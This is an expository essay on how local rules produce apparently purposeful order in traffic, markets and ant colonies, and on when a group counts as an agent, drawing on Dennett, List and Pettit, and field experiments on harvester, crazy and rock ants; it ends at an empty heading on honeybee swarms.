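# Apparent purpose in ant colonies, markets and crowds: how rules produce order, and when a group is an agent

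## What order, design and agency mean, and why groups look purposeful

Ant colonies, flocks, crowds and markets often seem to pursue goals. A colony settles on the shorter path to food, a flock turns away from a hawk, and a market sends grain to a town with a poor harvest, though no member needs to know what the whole group is doing. Biologists, economists and philosophers study this appearance under names such as self-organisation, spontaneous order and collective agency. They ask how such order arises without a planner, and when a group really has goals of its own.

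A traffic jam is one of the simplest examples. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, put drivers on a flat circular track, 314 metres around, inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. The track had no junctions or narrow stretches. The drivers were college students in cars of the same model, with instructions to drive safely in their own manner at a target speed of 30 km/h. In a session with 25 cars, traffic flowed. In a session with 30, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars formed and travelled backwards around the circle at about 20 km/h, although the cars themselves only moved forwards. Close to the threshold, with 28 to 30 cars, the researchers recorded both free flow and jams at the same density.

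No driver wanted the jam or needed to see all of it for it to form. A driver who comes up on a slower car brakes a little late and too hard, so the driver behind has to brake even harder. The disturbance grows if the gaps between cars are too narrow to absorb it. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves against the direction of traffic.

### Weak and strong emergence

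Each driver on the track followed a local rule, one by which a member responds only to what it can sense nearby, without knowing the state of the whole. The jam is a case of emergence, in which the parts' interactions produce a pattern in the whole that no part contains or aims at. G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Emergence*, and writers have since used it for very different things. Some apply it to any property that a whole has and its parts lack. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990) that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of such properties, so the word would pick out nothing of interest.

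Weak emergence is narrower. A weakly emergent pattern follows from the rules and the starting position, but one has to work through the rules step by step to find it. The usual example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. At every tick, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next tick. No cell ever moves, yet one arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four ticks one square further along the diagonal, and so crosses the grid. Few people would guess this from the rules, but anyone can confirm it by working through the ticks on squared paper.

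In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) instead defined truths about the whole as weakly emergent when they are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. By that definition, a jam might stop being emergent once a traffic engineer has learned to expect it. Chalmers had called emergence a psychological property that depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. The step-by-step wording comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997). Its advantage is that emergence depends on how much calculation the deduction takes, regardless of who is surprised by the answer.

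Strong emergence is the much larger claim that some truths about a whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about its parts. If such cases exist, physics needs further fundamental laws to connect the levels. Chalmers believed that there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argued that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. Many philosophers reject both arguments. Even if the arguments succeed, they do not show that colonies or markets are strongly emergent, because on Chalmers's view a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce the facts of biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness.

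So a jam, a swarm or a market price is weakly emergent at most, even when the whole appears to act on its members. A car in a jam, for example, stops because its driver responds to the car in front, and the local rule already covers that response.

### Designed or emergent, agent or not

Design here means the arrangement of parts by someone who intended the result. An agent is a system that has goals, keeps track of its surroundings and changes what it does to reach those goals. A group agent is a group that meets these conditions as a whole, not just one whose members meet them. Some systems are both designed and agents, some are designed but not agents, some are agents but not designed, and some are neither. People often overlook this and assume that anything with a purpose must have had a designer.

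| | Agent | Not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A company: founders set up its offices and procedures, and it revises its plans when sales fall short | A clock: a maker arranged its parts to show the time, but it will go on showing the wrong time indefinitely |
| **Emergent** | An animal: nobody arranged its parts, yet it looks for food and tries another route when the usual one is blocked | A traffic jam: nobody arranged it, and it pursues nothing |

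The company is the entry most open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Collective Intentionality* notes that the dominant view among English-speaking philosophers ties beliefs and intentions to individual minds or brains. A company has neither, so someone who holds that view will move it one cell to the right and attribute its apparent goals to directors and staff.

The same thing can have both designed and emergent features. Chalmers discusses a computer operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. Programmers designed the system, but the number 35 appears nowhere in the design. He therefore proposed calling a property of a designed system emergent when it was not among the designer's goals. So it makes sense to ask whether anyone intended a particular feature. For a whole company or city, the answer will usually be that some features were intended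 and others were not.

### Explaining order without a designer

For a long time, the way parts fit together to serve a use looked like proof of a designer. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. Its parts work together to tell the time, and wouldn't if they were shaped or arranged differently, so he reasoned that the watch must have had a maker. The parts of an eye also work together for a use, so he concluded that the eye must have had a maker too. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave another explanation. Organisms vary, offspring inherit many of the variations, and those that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common. Over many generations, small improvements add up to an organ as intricate as an eye without anyone intending the result.

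In Darwin's account, eyes have no designer but are still for seeing, in the sense that they persisted and spread because they let animals see. A jam has no comparable history, because jams leave no offspring and no past success at anything explains why they exist today. This difference matters for animal groups, since natural selection can shape the local rules of ants or bees according to what those rules do for the colony, though that does not make selection itself an agent. Chalmers observed that one can read the "goal" of evolution as copying genes, as the survival of organisms, or as producing particular traits such as intelligence, and that intelligence counts as emergent unless one takes it to be the goal. These different readings suggest that the goal is part of our description of evolution rather than of the process itself.

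Human institutions raised the same puzzle, although they are made up of intentional acts. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design. Friedrich Hayek later made the formula famous and applied it to prices. In a 2021 essay for Econlib, an online library of economics, Sternberg argued that the formula is misleading on its own because it doesn't distinguish an order from its components. People buy, sell and speak on purpose, but nobody intends the pattern that these acts form together, so a better formula would be an unintended order of intentional action.

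An order is therefore spontaneous only if no coordinator settled the outcome. A committee's report may be a compromise that no member wanted, but Sternberg does not count it as spontaneous because an agreed procedure produced it. The nineteenth-century serial novel, which the critic Paul Cantor had proposed as an example, does not qualify either. Dickens's readers reacted to each instalment without coordination, and their reactions shaped the plot, but somebody still decided what went into the next chapter. The novel as a genre does qualify, because it grew out of many authors' separate attempts to find readers.

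Econlib's essay also makes the stronger claim that interfering with spontaneous orders typically makes things worse. This does not follow from the definition, and traffic is a counterexample. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that on a ring road with 22 cars, a single automated car dissolved the stop-and-go waves and improved fuel economy. The wave came back when a human driver took over that car. A jam, like a market, is an unintended order that arises from intentional action, yet everyone in it is better off without it. The case for leaving markets alone therefore has to rest on something particular to markets, such as knowledge that traders have and planners lack.

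In "Invisible-Hand Explanations" (1978), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit examined what would count as explaining such an order. An invisible-hand explanation, named after Adam Smith's phrase for unplanned benefits, starts from a social pattern that looks designed. It must then describe how the pattern arises from the separate actions of many people who neither foresee it nor aim at it, and each step must be something people would do in the ordinary course of events. Carl Menger's account of money is a standard example. A trader who cannot find a direct swap accepts a good that other people take readily. This makes the good a little easier to pass on, which gives the next trader more reason to accept it, until nearly everyone takes it in payment.

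Because the explanation must describe a process, it is not enough to say that money is useful and that nobody invented it. Ullmann-Margalit also distinguished explaining how a pattern arose from explaining why it lasts. An institution may survive because it does something for its society, but we can infer little about its origin from that. Nor is a convincing account of how it arose unplanned evidence that it benefits anyone.

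### Two accounts of agency

We can explain how order arises without settling whether the ordered thing is an agent, as the animal and the jam show. Two accounts of agency have especially influenced discussions of groups.

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can reason from its physical make-up, from its function, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the set hour, or from the beliefs and desires one attributes to it, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to act rationally on both. *Good intentions* (Nguyen and van Buren, 2025) gives the example of predicting whether a friend will walk to the shop for eggs, where it helps more to consider what the friend believes and wants than the complex physical forces behind each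 step. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in rich detail is a believer, and there is no deeper fact for science to discover.

This does not make everything an agent, because attributing beliefs and desires to some things adds no predictive power. Dennett's own example was a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The description predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody knew that already. A traffic jam is only a slightly better candidate. Someone might say that it wants to travel upstream, and it does travel upstream. But the drivers' local rule is relevant to the jam's speed, the density at which it forms and the effect of one automated car, while the supposed desire helps predict none of these.

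In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for agency, all concerning how a system works inside. An agent has states that represent how things are in its environment, states that motivate it by specifying how things should be, and a capacity to act on both, so that it intervenes when the world does not match the specification. Their example is a small robot on a table with some cylinders. It registers whether a cylinder is standing or lying down, and when it finds one on its side, it moves over and sets it upright. The conditions don't require consciousness or a single body, which is why List and Pettit think some groups meet them. A company's accounts and reports represent its situation, its targets motivate it, and its staff act on both. The targets can stay in force after the people who adopted them leave.

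For most animals the two accounts agree. They can disagree about a puppet, whose movements are easiest to predict by attributing beliefs and desires to the character on stage. The beliefs and desires that produce those movements are the puppeteer's, so under List and Pettit's conditions the puppeteer is the agent. A group can likewise behave like an agent when all the beliefs and desires belong to one leader, or to each member separately, though this is harder to notice. A group could still be an agent even if no single member has its goal in mind, since no single neuron has a person's goals either.

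A group can also be more than a collection of individuals without being an agent. Two friends who carry a sofa downstairs share an intention, and it would be odd to explain this as two separate errands, but the pair need not be a third agent. In a paper for Minds Online, a philosophy web conference, Roelofs defends explaining what people do collectively by beliefs and desires that are neither a mere sum of individual attitudes nor the attitudes of a full group agent. A group's behaviour can therefore make sense in terms of what "they" want even if the group is not an agent.

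### How readily people see intention

One reason for caution is that it takes very little to make people see intention. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around, into and out of a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They made the figures from cardboard and moved them slightly between photographs. Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice.

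The first group, of 34, only had to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 wrote about living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story, often of two men and a woman. The second group, of 36, had to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, so their responses don't show that people do this spontaneously, but their agreement with one another is more informative. Thirty-five of them used words such as aggressive, mean or bully for the large triangle, and half explained the triangles' fight as two men fighting over the disc. The third group, of 44, had similar instructions and saw the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more.

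Heider and Simmel traced these readings to features of the movement. Viewers saw the figures as pushing the door, never the reverse, apparently because the figures moved by themselves in other scenes and the door did not. When one figure struck another, the one that moved first seemed to be the attacker, so running the film backwards made the victim look like the attacker. When two figures moved one behind the other, the viewer's picture of their characters decided whether the one behind seemed to be chasing or the one in front seemed to be leading. They compared this to seeing two animals run through high grass, where a viewer would take a dog behind a rabbit to be chasing it but a small rabbit behind a big one to be following.

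The viewers may not have been mistaken, because there were real intentions behind the movements, though not in the triangles. Two psychologists had moved the cardboard, and their own scene list includes the triangles fighting and the large one chasing the others. A later experiment, reported in *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), used 30-second cartoons in which three to nine items moved by simple rules, with no script. Observers still wrote stories about them.

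The effect extends to groups. In "The Perceived Intentionality of Groups" (1999), Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres adapted the 1944 film so that some viewers saw single shapes and others saw clusters of shapes, with each cluster moving together as one character. When viewers described what they had seen, they attributed purposes and intentions to the clusters about as readily as to the single shapes. Moving together was enough to make several shapes seem like one character, although neither the cluster nor any shape in it had a mind.

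Jenkins (2014) found evidence that people can reason about a group's beliefs and desires over and above those of its members. In a second experiment, activity in brain regions associated with thinking about minds did not distinguish groups from individuals, whether participants read statements about mental states or predicted behaviour. This finding concerns observers' brains, and would be the same if every attribution of a mental state to a group were a convenient fiction. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* reports that the more mind people see in a group, the less they see in its members. List and Pettit's conditions give no reason for such a trade-off, since a company with a plan can consist of people with plans of their own. So at least some of what people perceive in groups seems to come from how they divide their attention, not from the groups.

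Self-propelled movement, pursuit and moving together made the figures in the films look like agents. Real animals and real teams show the same cues, so a habit of seeing agents wherever these cues appear will often be right. Heider and Simmel said they were studying what the response depends on, not whether it was correct. Determining whether it is correct requires examining the system instead of the observer.

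### Three questions for any case

Explaining which rules produce the order requires describing what each member senses and how it responds, in enough detail to derive or simulate the pattern. For the jam, the rule is roughly to hold the target speed and brake when the car ahead gets close.

The order in a group may serve the goals of its members, of a designer, or of the group itself. In living things, it may also serve a function that selection has built up without anyone having a goal. Free-flowing traffic serves each driver, but a traffic jam serves nobody. The jam's regular shape and steady speed are not evidence that it has a purpose.

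The most informative question is usually what happens when following the rules no longer serves that goal. As long as conditions stay the same, a system that pursues a goal and a system whose rules happen to lead there can behave identically. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes, can reveal the difference. An agent should find another way to its goal, within the limits of what it can sense and do. One failure proves little, since animals and people also persist in habits that have stopped working, and one success may only show that the rules covered that case too. On the Nagoya track, drivers braked for the car ahead, which kept them safe at every density. They continued to do so above roughly 28 cars, even though braking then prevented them from holding the speed they had been asked to keep.

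## Ant colonies that forage and clear paths by local signals

Biologists can alter a single signal in an ant colony and count what the ants do next. Red harvester ants, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, live in the deserts of the American Southwest and eat seeds that wind and floods scatter over the ground. One ant can carry a seed home, so foragers search alone and lay no scent trails to particular places. Foragers lose water to the dry air, and the colony regains water by breaking down the fats in the seeds they bring back. The colony therefore has to regulate how many ants are outside at once, and it does this without any ant counting the foragers or giving orders.

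### How returning ants send others out

A forager almost always keeps searching until it finds a seed, then carries it straight home. Foragers come back sooner when seeds are plentiful, so their rate of return reflects the food supply. They drop their seeds in a narrow entrance tunnel, 5 to 10 cm long, where other foragers wait for their next trip. The waiting ants touch the arrivals with their antennae, recognize by smell that they are foragers with food, and leave sooner if these contacts are frequent.

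Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, turned this into a model with four parameters. Time passes in equal slots, and α is the rate at which ants leave the nest:

αₙ = max(αₙ₋₁ − qDₙ₋₁ + cAₙ − d, floor)

Here Aₙ is the number of foragers that return with food in slot n, and Dₙ is the number that leave. The rate αₙ rises by c with each return and falls by q with each departure, because a departure leaves one fewer ant waiting in the tunnel. It also falls by d in every slot, since ants respond weakly to rare contacts, but it never drops below a floor, since a few ants go out even when none come back. Dₙ is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, with an average of αₙ.

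Suppose that slots last one second, that c and q are both 0.05, that d is zero and that the rate starts at 0.50 ants per second. With made-up numbers of returning and departing ants, four seconds might go like this:

| Second | Ants returning | Departure rate | Ants leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 | 2 |
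| 4 | 0 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 1 |

On average, the departure rate in this example closes a twentieth of its gap to the return rate every second. If returns stop, the departure rate halves about every 14 seconds until it reaches the floor. If returns resume, it takes about 14 seconds to close half the gap, so departures lag behind returns. With other values of c and q, the departure rate settles at c/q times the return rate.

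Prabhakar and colleagues compared the model with 62 field trials on 13 colonies near Rodeo, New Mexico. Four minutes into a 20-minute observation, the researchers began to hold back returning foragers, and they let them through again about three minutes later. Departures fell while the foragers were held back and recovered with a lag after their release. The colonies responded to the drop in returning foragers, which normally accompanies a food shortage, although the supply of seeds had not changed.

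Prabhakar and colleagues tested the equation by feeding in the recorded returns and choosing the value of c that best reproduced the departures in each trial. They fixed q at 0.05 and the floor at 0.01 ants per second, and set d to zero, so the trials did not test the decay term. Choosing a new c for every trial also makes a good fit easier to get. In a stricter check, they took c from two trials of a colony and applied it to that colony's other trials, which changed the error by 15.5% on average. Chance alone changed the error by 13% between runs at low foraging rates but only 2.6% at high ones, so the check is reassuring mainly at low rates. Real departures also followed returns less closely than simulated ones did. The researchers suspected that the shape of each nest and the weather account for some of the difference.

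Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, manipulated forager returns in 94 trials over three years and found that each returning forager had more effect on departures in humid air. Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, modelled foraging over longer periods, in which the ants that leave are also the ones that later return. This creates positive feedback, because returns prompt departures and departures lead to more returns. In the model, foraging settles at a steady rate if the waiting ants respond readily enough to contacts, and dies out if they don't. Pagliara and colleagues proposed that time in hot, dry air makes foragers less responsive, which would explain why colonies stop foraging in the afternoon heat even though seeds remain.

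In other species, foraging depends on hunger inside the nest. Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency*, tracked *Camponotus sanctus* ants that carry liquid food in an internal pouch, the crop, and pass it to nestmates mouth to mouth. Foragers tended to move deeper into the nest when their crops were more than about 45% full, and towards the exit when they were less full. Hungry nestmates empty a forager's crop quickly, so it soon leaves to fetch more. In a simulation with these rules, trips became less frequent in proportion to how full the colony was, as in the real nests. The rules set only the direction of the simulated forager's next step, and include no decision to leave and no estimate of the colony's hunger.

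### Scent trails and ant mills

Many ants that feed on larger or more concentrated food use pheromones, chemicals that carry signals between animals of one species. An ant that finds food lays a trail on its way home. Other ants have a slight tendency to move towards the trail, and those that reach the food add more marks. When two routes lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one complete their trips sooner, so that route collects marks faster at first and attracts more of the ants that follow. The colony can settle on the shorter route without any ant comparing the two.

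The same feedback can also strengthen a trail that leads nowhere. Army ants are nearly blind and follow the scent and touch of the ants ahead. If a group loses contact with the main column, its leading ants may come across the trail of the ants behind them and follow it. The group then forms a closed loop, known as an ant mill, and every lap strengthens the scent. In *Edge of the Jungle* (1921), the American naturalist William Beebe described a mill in British Guiana that was about 370 metres around and took each ant about two and a half hours to circle. It lasted two days, and many ants died of exhaustion before a few strayed from the loop and led the others away.

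The mill broke up because some ants followed the rule badly, and nothing suggests that the group had noticed it was going in circles. A human search party that passed the same tree every few hours would try something else. Following a trail leads ants to food if the ant that laid it had found some, but the rule doesn't require them to check whether it had.

### Clearing a path for a load

The longhorn crazy ant, *Paratrechina longicornis*, is about 3 mm long and is one of the few animals that carry large loads in groups. While some ants haul a dead insect home, others pick up bits of gravel well ahead of it. Ofer Feinerman, whose laboratory at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science discovered this, told The Debrief that the ants appeared to understand the difficulties ahead and to be helping their friends in advance.

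In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) set up an arena about a metre from the entrance of a wild nest. They replaced the gravel with beads 1.5 mm across and usually pinned the food so that the ants could turn it but not drag it over the beads. In 25 of these trials, the ants cleared 292 beads. They favoured beads about 4 cm from the food on the side facing the nest. They carried the beads about 5 cm and dropped them mostly off the route, which left a lane with fewer obstacles.

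Clearing the path matters a great deal for a large load. When the food was free to move, it took a median of 12.8 seconds to pass through an empty corridor 3 cm long, but 182.3 seconds when the corridor held 70 to 75 beads. The load could not pass until the ants had removed most of the beads, so the beads caused a delay of nearly three minutes, which is roughly the most that clearing them beforehand could save. Single ants carrying crumbs needed about one second without beads and two with them. Ants also cleared far fewer beads around crumbs, 12 in six trials compared with 259 in four trials with a large piece of the same food.

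The ants that clear the path may not know about the load, though their work looks planned. Of 18 clearing ants that the researchers followed in one trial, ten never touched the load. Fresh scent explained the clearing. One researcher selected 155 encounters between an ant and a bead, and another, who did not know how they ended, looked for an ant laying pheromone within 2 cm during the two seconds before contact. An ant had done so in 97.2% of the encounters that ended in an ant's first clearing. Crowding did not explain the clearing, since ants that removed a bead had met about as many nestmates in the previous ten seconds as ants that left one alone.

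That link can explain why clearing depends on the size of the food. Of the ants returning from a large piece, 17 out of 22 laid marks, compared with 10 out of 42 returning from crumbs. The marks also drew many more ants to the large piece, where the median peak was 130, compared with 7 around the crumbs. With more ants laying more marks, an ant was far more likely to come across a bead and a fresh mark together.

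Fonio and colleagues offered ants canned tuna oil to separate the effect of the marks from that of the load. The oil gives ants no solid load to carry, but 89.5% of those that reached it in the first ten minutes laid marks. Some ants cleared beads, as the researchers had predicted. This is strong evidence that clearing doesn't require a load. It is slightly weaker evidence that marks alone are enough, because tuna oil differs from cat food in other ways and the researchers didn't apply the pheromone by hand.

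The rule also changes once an ant has started clearing. In a larger sample, 42 of the 167 clearing ants removed more than one bead, and they accounted for 289 of the 414 beads cleared. These ants, one of which cleared 64 beads in succession, did not need a fresh mark for each further bead.

### A goal of the colony or a rule that misfired

Fonio and colleagues concluded that individual ants have no representation of what the clearing is for, and that its goal-directedness emerges at the level of the group. In their view, the colony anticipates the load's path using representations that are scent marks on the ground, not in any ant's head. The evidence that individual ants aren't planning for the load is convincing, since ants that have never met the load clear beads even when there isn't one.

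However, the tuna oil test is the only one in which the two descriptions lead to different predictions, and its result favors the local rule over the claim about the group. A colony with the goal of clearing the way for a load would have had no reason to clear anything. The ants cleared the beads anyway, as expected if they remove beads near fresh marks.

In most of the experiments, the food was pinned in place, and ants cleared a path that it could never take. The group could still have a goal and be making a mistake, since heavy marking usually does mean that there is something heavy to carry. Firefighters who answer a false alarm still have the goal of putting out fires, but they go home when they find no fire. To support the comparison, one would need to show that ants stop clearing sooner when no load arrives, or that they turn to another route when someone keeps putting the beads back.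 The experiments did not test either possibility.

The colony falls short of List and Pettit's conditions for agency. A clearing ant resembles their robot with the cylinders, since it detects a bead near a mark and removes it, and the marks may also count as a crude representation of the route. But the experiments revealed nothing in the colony that compares the state of the path with what the load requires and acts on the difference. The simpler reading is that a useful rule misfired. The rule's usefulness does not show that natural selection shaped it for this purpose. Fonio and colleagues leave open how the behaviour evolved, noting that the species often moves its nests, does not dig them, and was not previously known to clear pebbles.

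### A puzzle for ants and people

Carrying the load is a better candidate for collective goal-seeking, because the group changes course when it gets stuck. For *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020) scattered small cubes at random between a ring-shaped load and the nest. Single ants could fit through gaps that were too small for the load. Groups carried the load through mazes where the cubes made up to 55% of the area impassable to it, close to the 60% at which most mazes have no way through. At intermediate densities, they did much better than a simulated ring that drifted towards the nest with random jolts.

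The advantage came largely from ants that were not carrying. They spread out up to about 10 cm around a trapped load, and when one of them took hold, it briefly steered the whole group. The ants took disproportionately long to escape traps much deeper than 10 cm. When the researchers stopped individual ants from entering a trap by the detour routes, the carriers explored less of it. So some of the group's apparent cleverness is local knowledge that individuals bring in. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that collective motion helps the ants roll a load around rocks, while individuals free it from dead ends.

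In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025, published online December 2024), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people a harder puzzle. Both had to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, which it fits through only after an indirect series of turns. The ants, which mistook the T for food, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. Some groups of people wore surgical masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on the handles (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. Humans*, 2024).

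Ants did better in larger groups. Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, read the success rates off the paper's charts: large groups of ants always solved the puzzle eventually, small groups about half the time, and single ants very rarely. People working alone solved it in under 13 attempts about 60% of the time, talking groups about 75% and silent groups about 17%. Silent groups tended to agree quickly on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. People did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human solvers. The claim in the subtitle of Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) that a group of ants beats a group of humans is therefore an exaggeration.

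Large groups of ants are better at moving a load because they keep going in one direction for longer. In a simulation that closely reproduced their performance, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. It then becomes a follower and tends to pull in whatever direction its part of the load is moving. With seven carriers, one newcomer can turn the load, and the group wanders and gets trapped. With 80, most ants are followers at any moment, and their aligned pulls outweigh the newcomer's. When their load hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening, much as a person can get through many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall.

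Dreyer and colleagues call this an emergent short-term memory. In a passage from their paper quoted in *Watch Ants Outsmart Humans In The Piano Movers Puzzle* (Felton, 2024), they write that the ants' collective alignment stores the current direction of motion, like the aligned spins of atoms in a magnet. No ant has to remember it. This is memory only in the modest sense that a state outlasts its cause and affects what happens next, and it contains no record of which moves have failed. The pull towards the nest, the closest thing here to a goal, comes from individual ants. The group adds persistence, which is enough to solve a puzzle that defeats nearly every ant working alone.

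The ants can become too persistent. Popular Science's *Crazy Ants Cooperate To Carry Food* reports that when Feinerman's team gave ants an unusually large object, so many followers took hold that the group could not find its way around obstacles. The carriers followed the same rule that had worked well in smaller groups, but there were too many of them for a well-informed newcomer to influence the group.

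Ants can sometimes move an object together without a shared direction. For *Heuristic rules for cooperative transport in wood ant nest maintenance*, Arscott, Buehlmann and colleagues (2026) laid sticks across the entrances of wood ant nests, and the ants dragged them off. Once a stick was moving, a second ant took hold of it faster and more precisely than the first ant had. Ants also held on longer and changed their grip less when the pulling was effective. An ant can respond to how the stick moves without knowing where the stick should go or that another ant is holding it.

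### What the language of agency adds

Deborah Gordon, a Stanford biologist who co-authored the harvester ant models, has studied the New Mexico colonies for decades. In *Collective behavior in relation with changing environments* (2023), she argues that the idea of agency helps describe collective behaviour because it specifies what objectives a system meets. Researchers can then relate the behaviour to the conditions it deals with. For a harvester colony, the relevant objective is to collect food without losing too much water.

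The departure equation predicts how many ants will leave for a given c, but it gives no reason why c should be larger in humid air or why a biologist should measure humidity. Stating the colony's objective provides those reasons. It also lets biologists compare species with different rules. Harvester ants adjust their trips through contacts in a tunnel and *Camponotus* ants through the contents of their crops, but for both species biologists can ask how well the result fits what the colony needs.

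Gordon's usage requires less than List and Pettit's conditions, since a system can meet an objective without representing it internally. A thermostat keeps a room warm, but biologists would learn little by describing it as wanting something. Her proposal is closer to Dennett's intentional stance, because both judge a description by how much it helps an observer to predict.

Harvester ant colonies differ widely in how they respond to dry conditions. *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss* (2023) reports that about 38% of colonies consistently foraged less on dry days, another 40% did so in some years, and the remaining 22% did not cut back and at times even foraged more. Friedman, Greene and Gordon (2019), in *The physiology of forager hydration*, found that foragers from colonies that cut back in dry conditions lost water and coordination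 faster than foragers from colonies that did not. In the field, ants with extra water made more trips than their nestmates. A colony's seemingly prudent policy of saving water may therefore largely reflect how well its individual foragers tolerate dry air.

The trials in which researchers held back returning ants show another limit of describing a colony by its objective. The colony sent out fewer ants although neither the seeds nor the air had changed, and an objective stated in terms of food and water does not explain why. The description can account for this if it adds that the colony treats returning foragers as its evidence of food, and was misled. But biologists know to add this only because they had already worked out the local rule.

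## Ant colonies and honeybee swarms choosing a nest

Rock ants, *Temnothorax albipennis*, live in small colonies inside fragile cracks in rock. When a crack breaks open, the colony has to move, and it usually settles in the best of several cavities within reach. A honeybee swarm that has left its hive does much the same with hollow trees. Of all the things animal groups do, this comes closest to a decision, because a colony choosing a nest keeps several options open, gathers information on each and then commits to one. Ants carrying a load together keep a direction but no record of the alternatives.

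### How rock ants move house

Scouts leave the damaged nest and search separately. A scout that finds a cavity inspects its size, darkness and entrance width. If the cavity is good enough, the scout returns and leads a single nestmate to it, a slow procedure called tandem running. The recruit inspects the cavity for itself and may then lead others. Once the number of ants inside reaches a certain level, the quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates and start carrying the queen, the brood and the remaining workers there, which is much faster. According to *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, the probability that a scout switches to carrying rises very steeply around the quorum, so most or all of the colony usually ends up in the nest that fills first.

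Biologists had two explanations for why the better nest fills first. Ants that have seen both nests might recruit only to the better one, or ants might hesitate longer before recruiting to a poor one. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) proposed a simpler rule, in which each ant has its own fixed threshold. An ant accepts a nest that seems to exceed its threshold and otherwise keeps searching, without remembering the nests it has rejected. In their simulation, which varied thresholds and errors of judgement, ants accepted the good nest on an average of 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%.

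Suppose that 100 scouts search, and that on each visit a scout is equally likely to reach either nest:

| Visit | At the good nest | Accept it | At the poor nest | Accept it | Still searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 38 | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| Second | 25 | 19 | 25 | 6 | 25 |

After two rounds, 57 ants support the good nest and 18 support the poor one. If each of them leads one nestmate to its nest, and these recruits accept at the same rates, the good nest gains about 43 more supporters and the poor nest about 4. The good nest now leads 100 to 22, although no ant has compared the two nests. Unlike the ants in this example, real ants would keep their thresholds from one visit to the next, so those still searching would tend to be the choosy ones.

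To find out whether real ants compare nests, Robinson and colleagues put radio tags on 752 ants from six colonies and offered each colony one good nest and two poor ones. An ant that compares nests should go back to the good one after seeing a poor one. Only 20 ants found the good nest, then a poor one, and then visited another nest before their colony reached a quorum. Eleven returned to the good nest and nine went on to the other poor nest, about what chance would produce. But 20 ants are too few to exclude a mild preference, and a model in which ants judge each nest against the ones they remember fitted the data on recruitment delays almost as well as one in which they don't compare nests.

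In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) therefore built automatic doors that read an ant's tag and stayed shut if the ant had already been inside the other nest, so no ant could compare the two. With the nests 45 cm apart, all three colonies chose the good one, just as they did when ants could enter both. Across all six colonies in the study, the median time until carrying began was 38 minutes with or without the restriction.

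So a colony can pick the better of two nests even when none of its ants has been able to compare them. The experiment provides less evidence about whether comparisons normally help. At 45 cm, only about one active ant in nine visited both nests when free to do so, so the doors prevented few comparisons.

The other three colonies had nests only 10 cm apart and often split between them. Two split when the doors prevented comparison, and all three split when the doors allowed it. In both conditions, the doors delayed the second ant of a tandem pair for seven seconds. Only three of ten such followers then entered the nest their leader had brought them to, and most of the others entered the one next door. Two nests can then reach the quorum at about the same time, and a scout that starts carrying cannot tell that others are carrying to a different nest.

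A colony that splits during a move can reunite. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) recorded this twice in a related species in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*. Reunions are better evidence of a colony-level goal than smooth moves are, because the ants reach the same result after the usual procedure has failed.

### Dances and quorums in honeybee swarms

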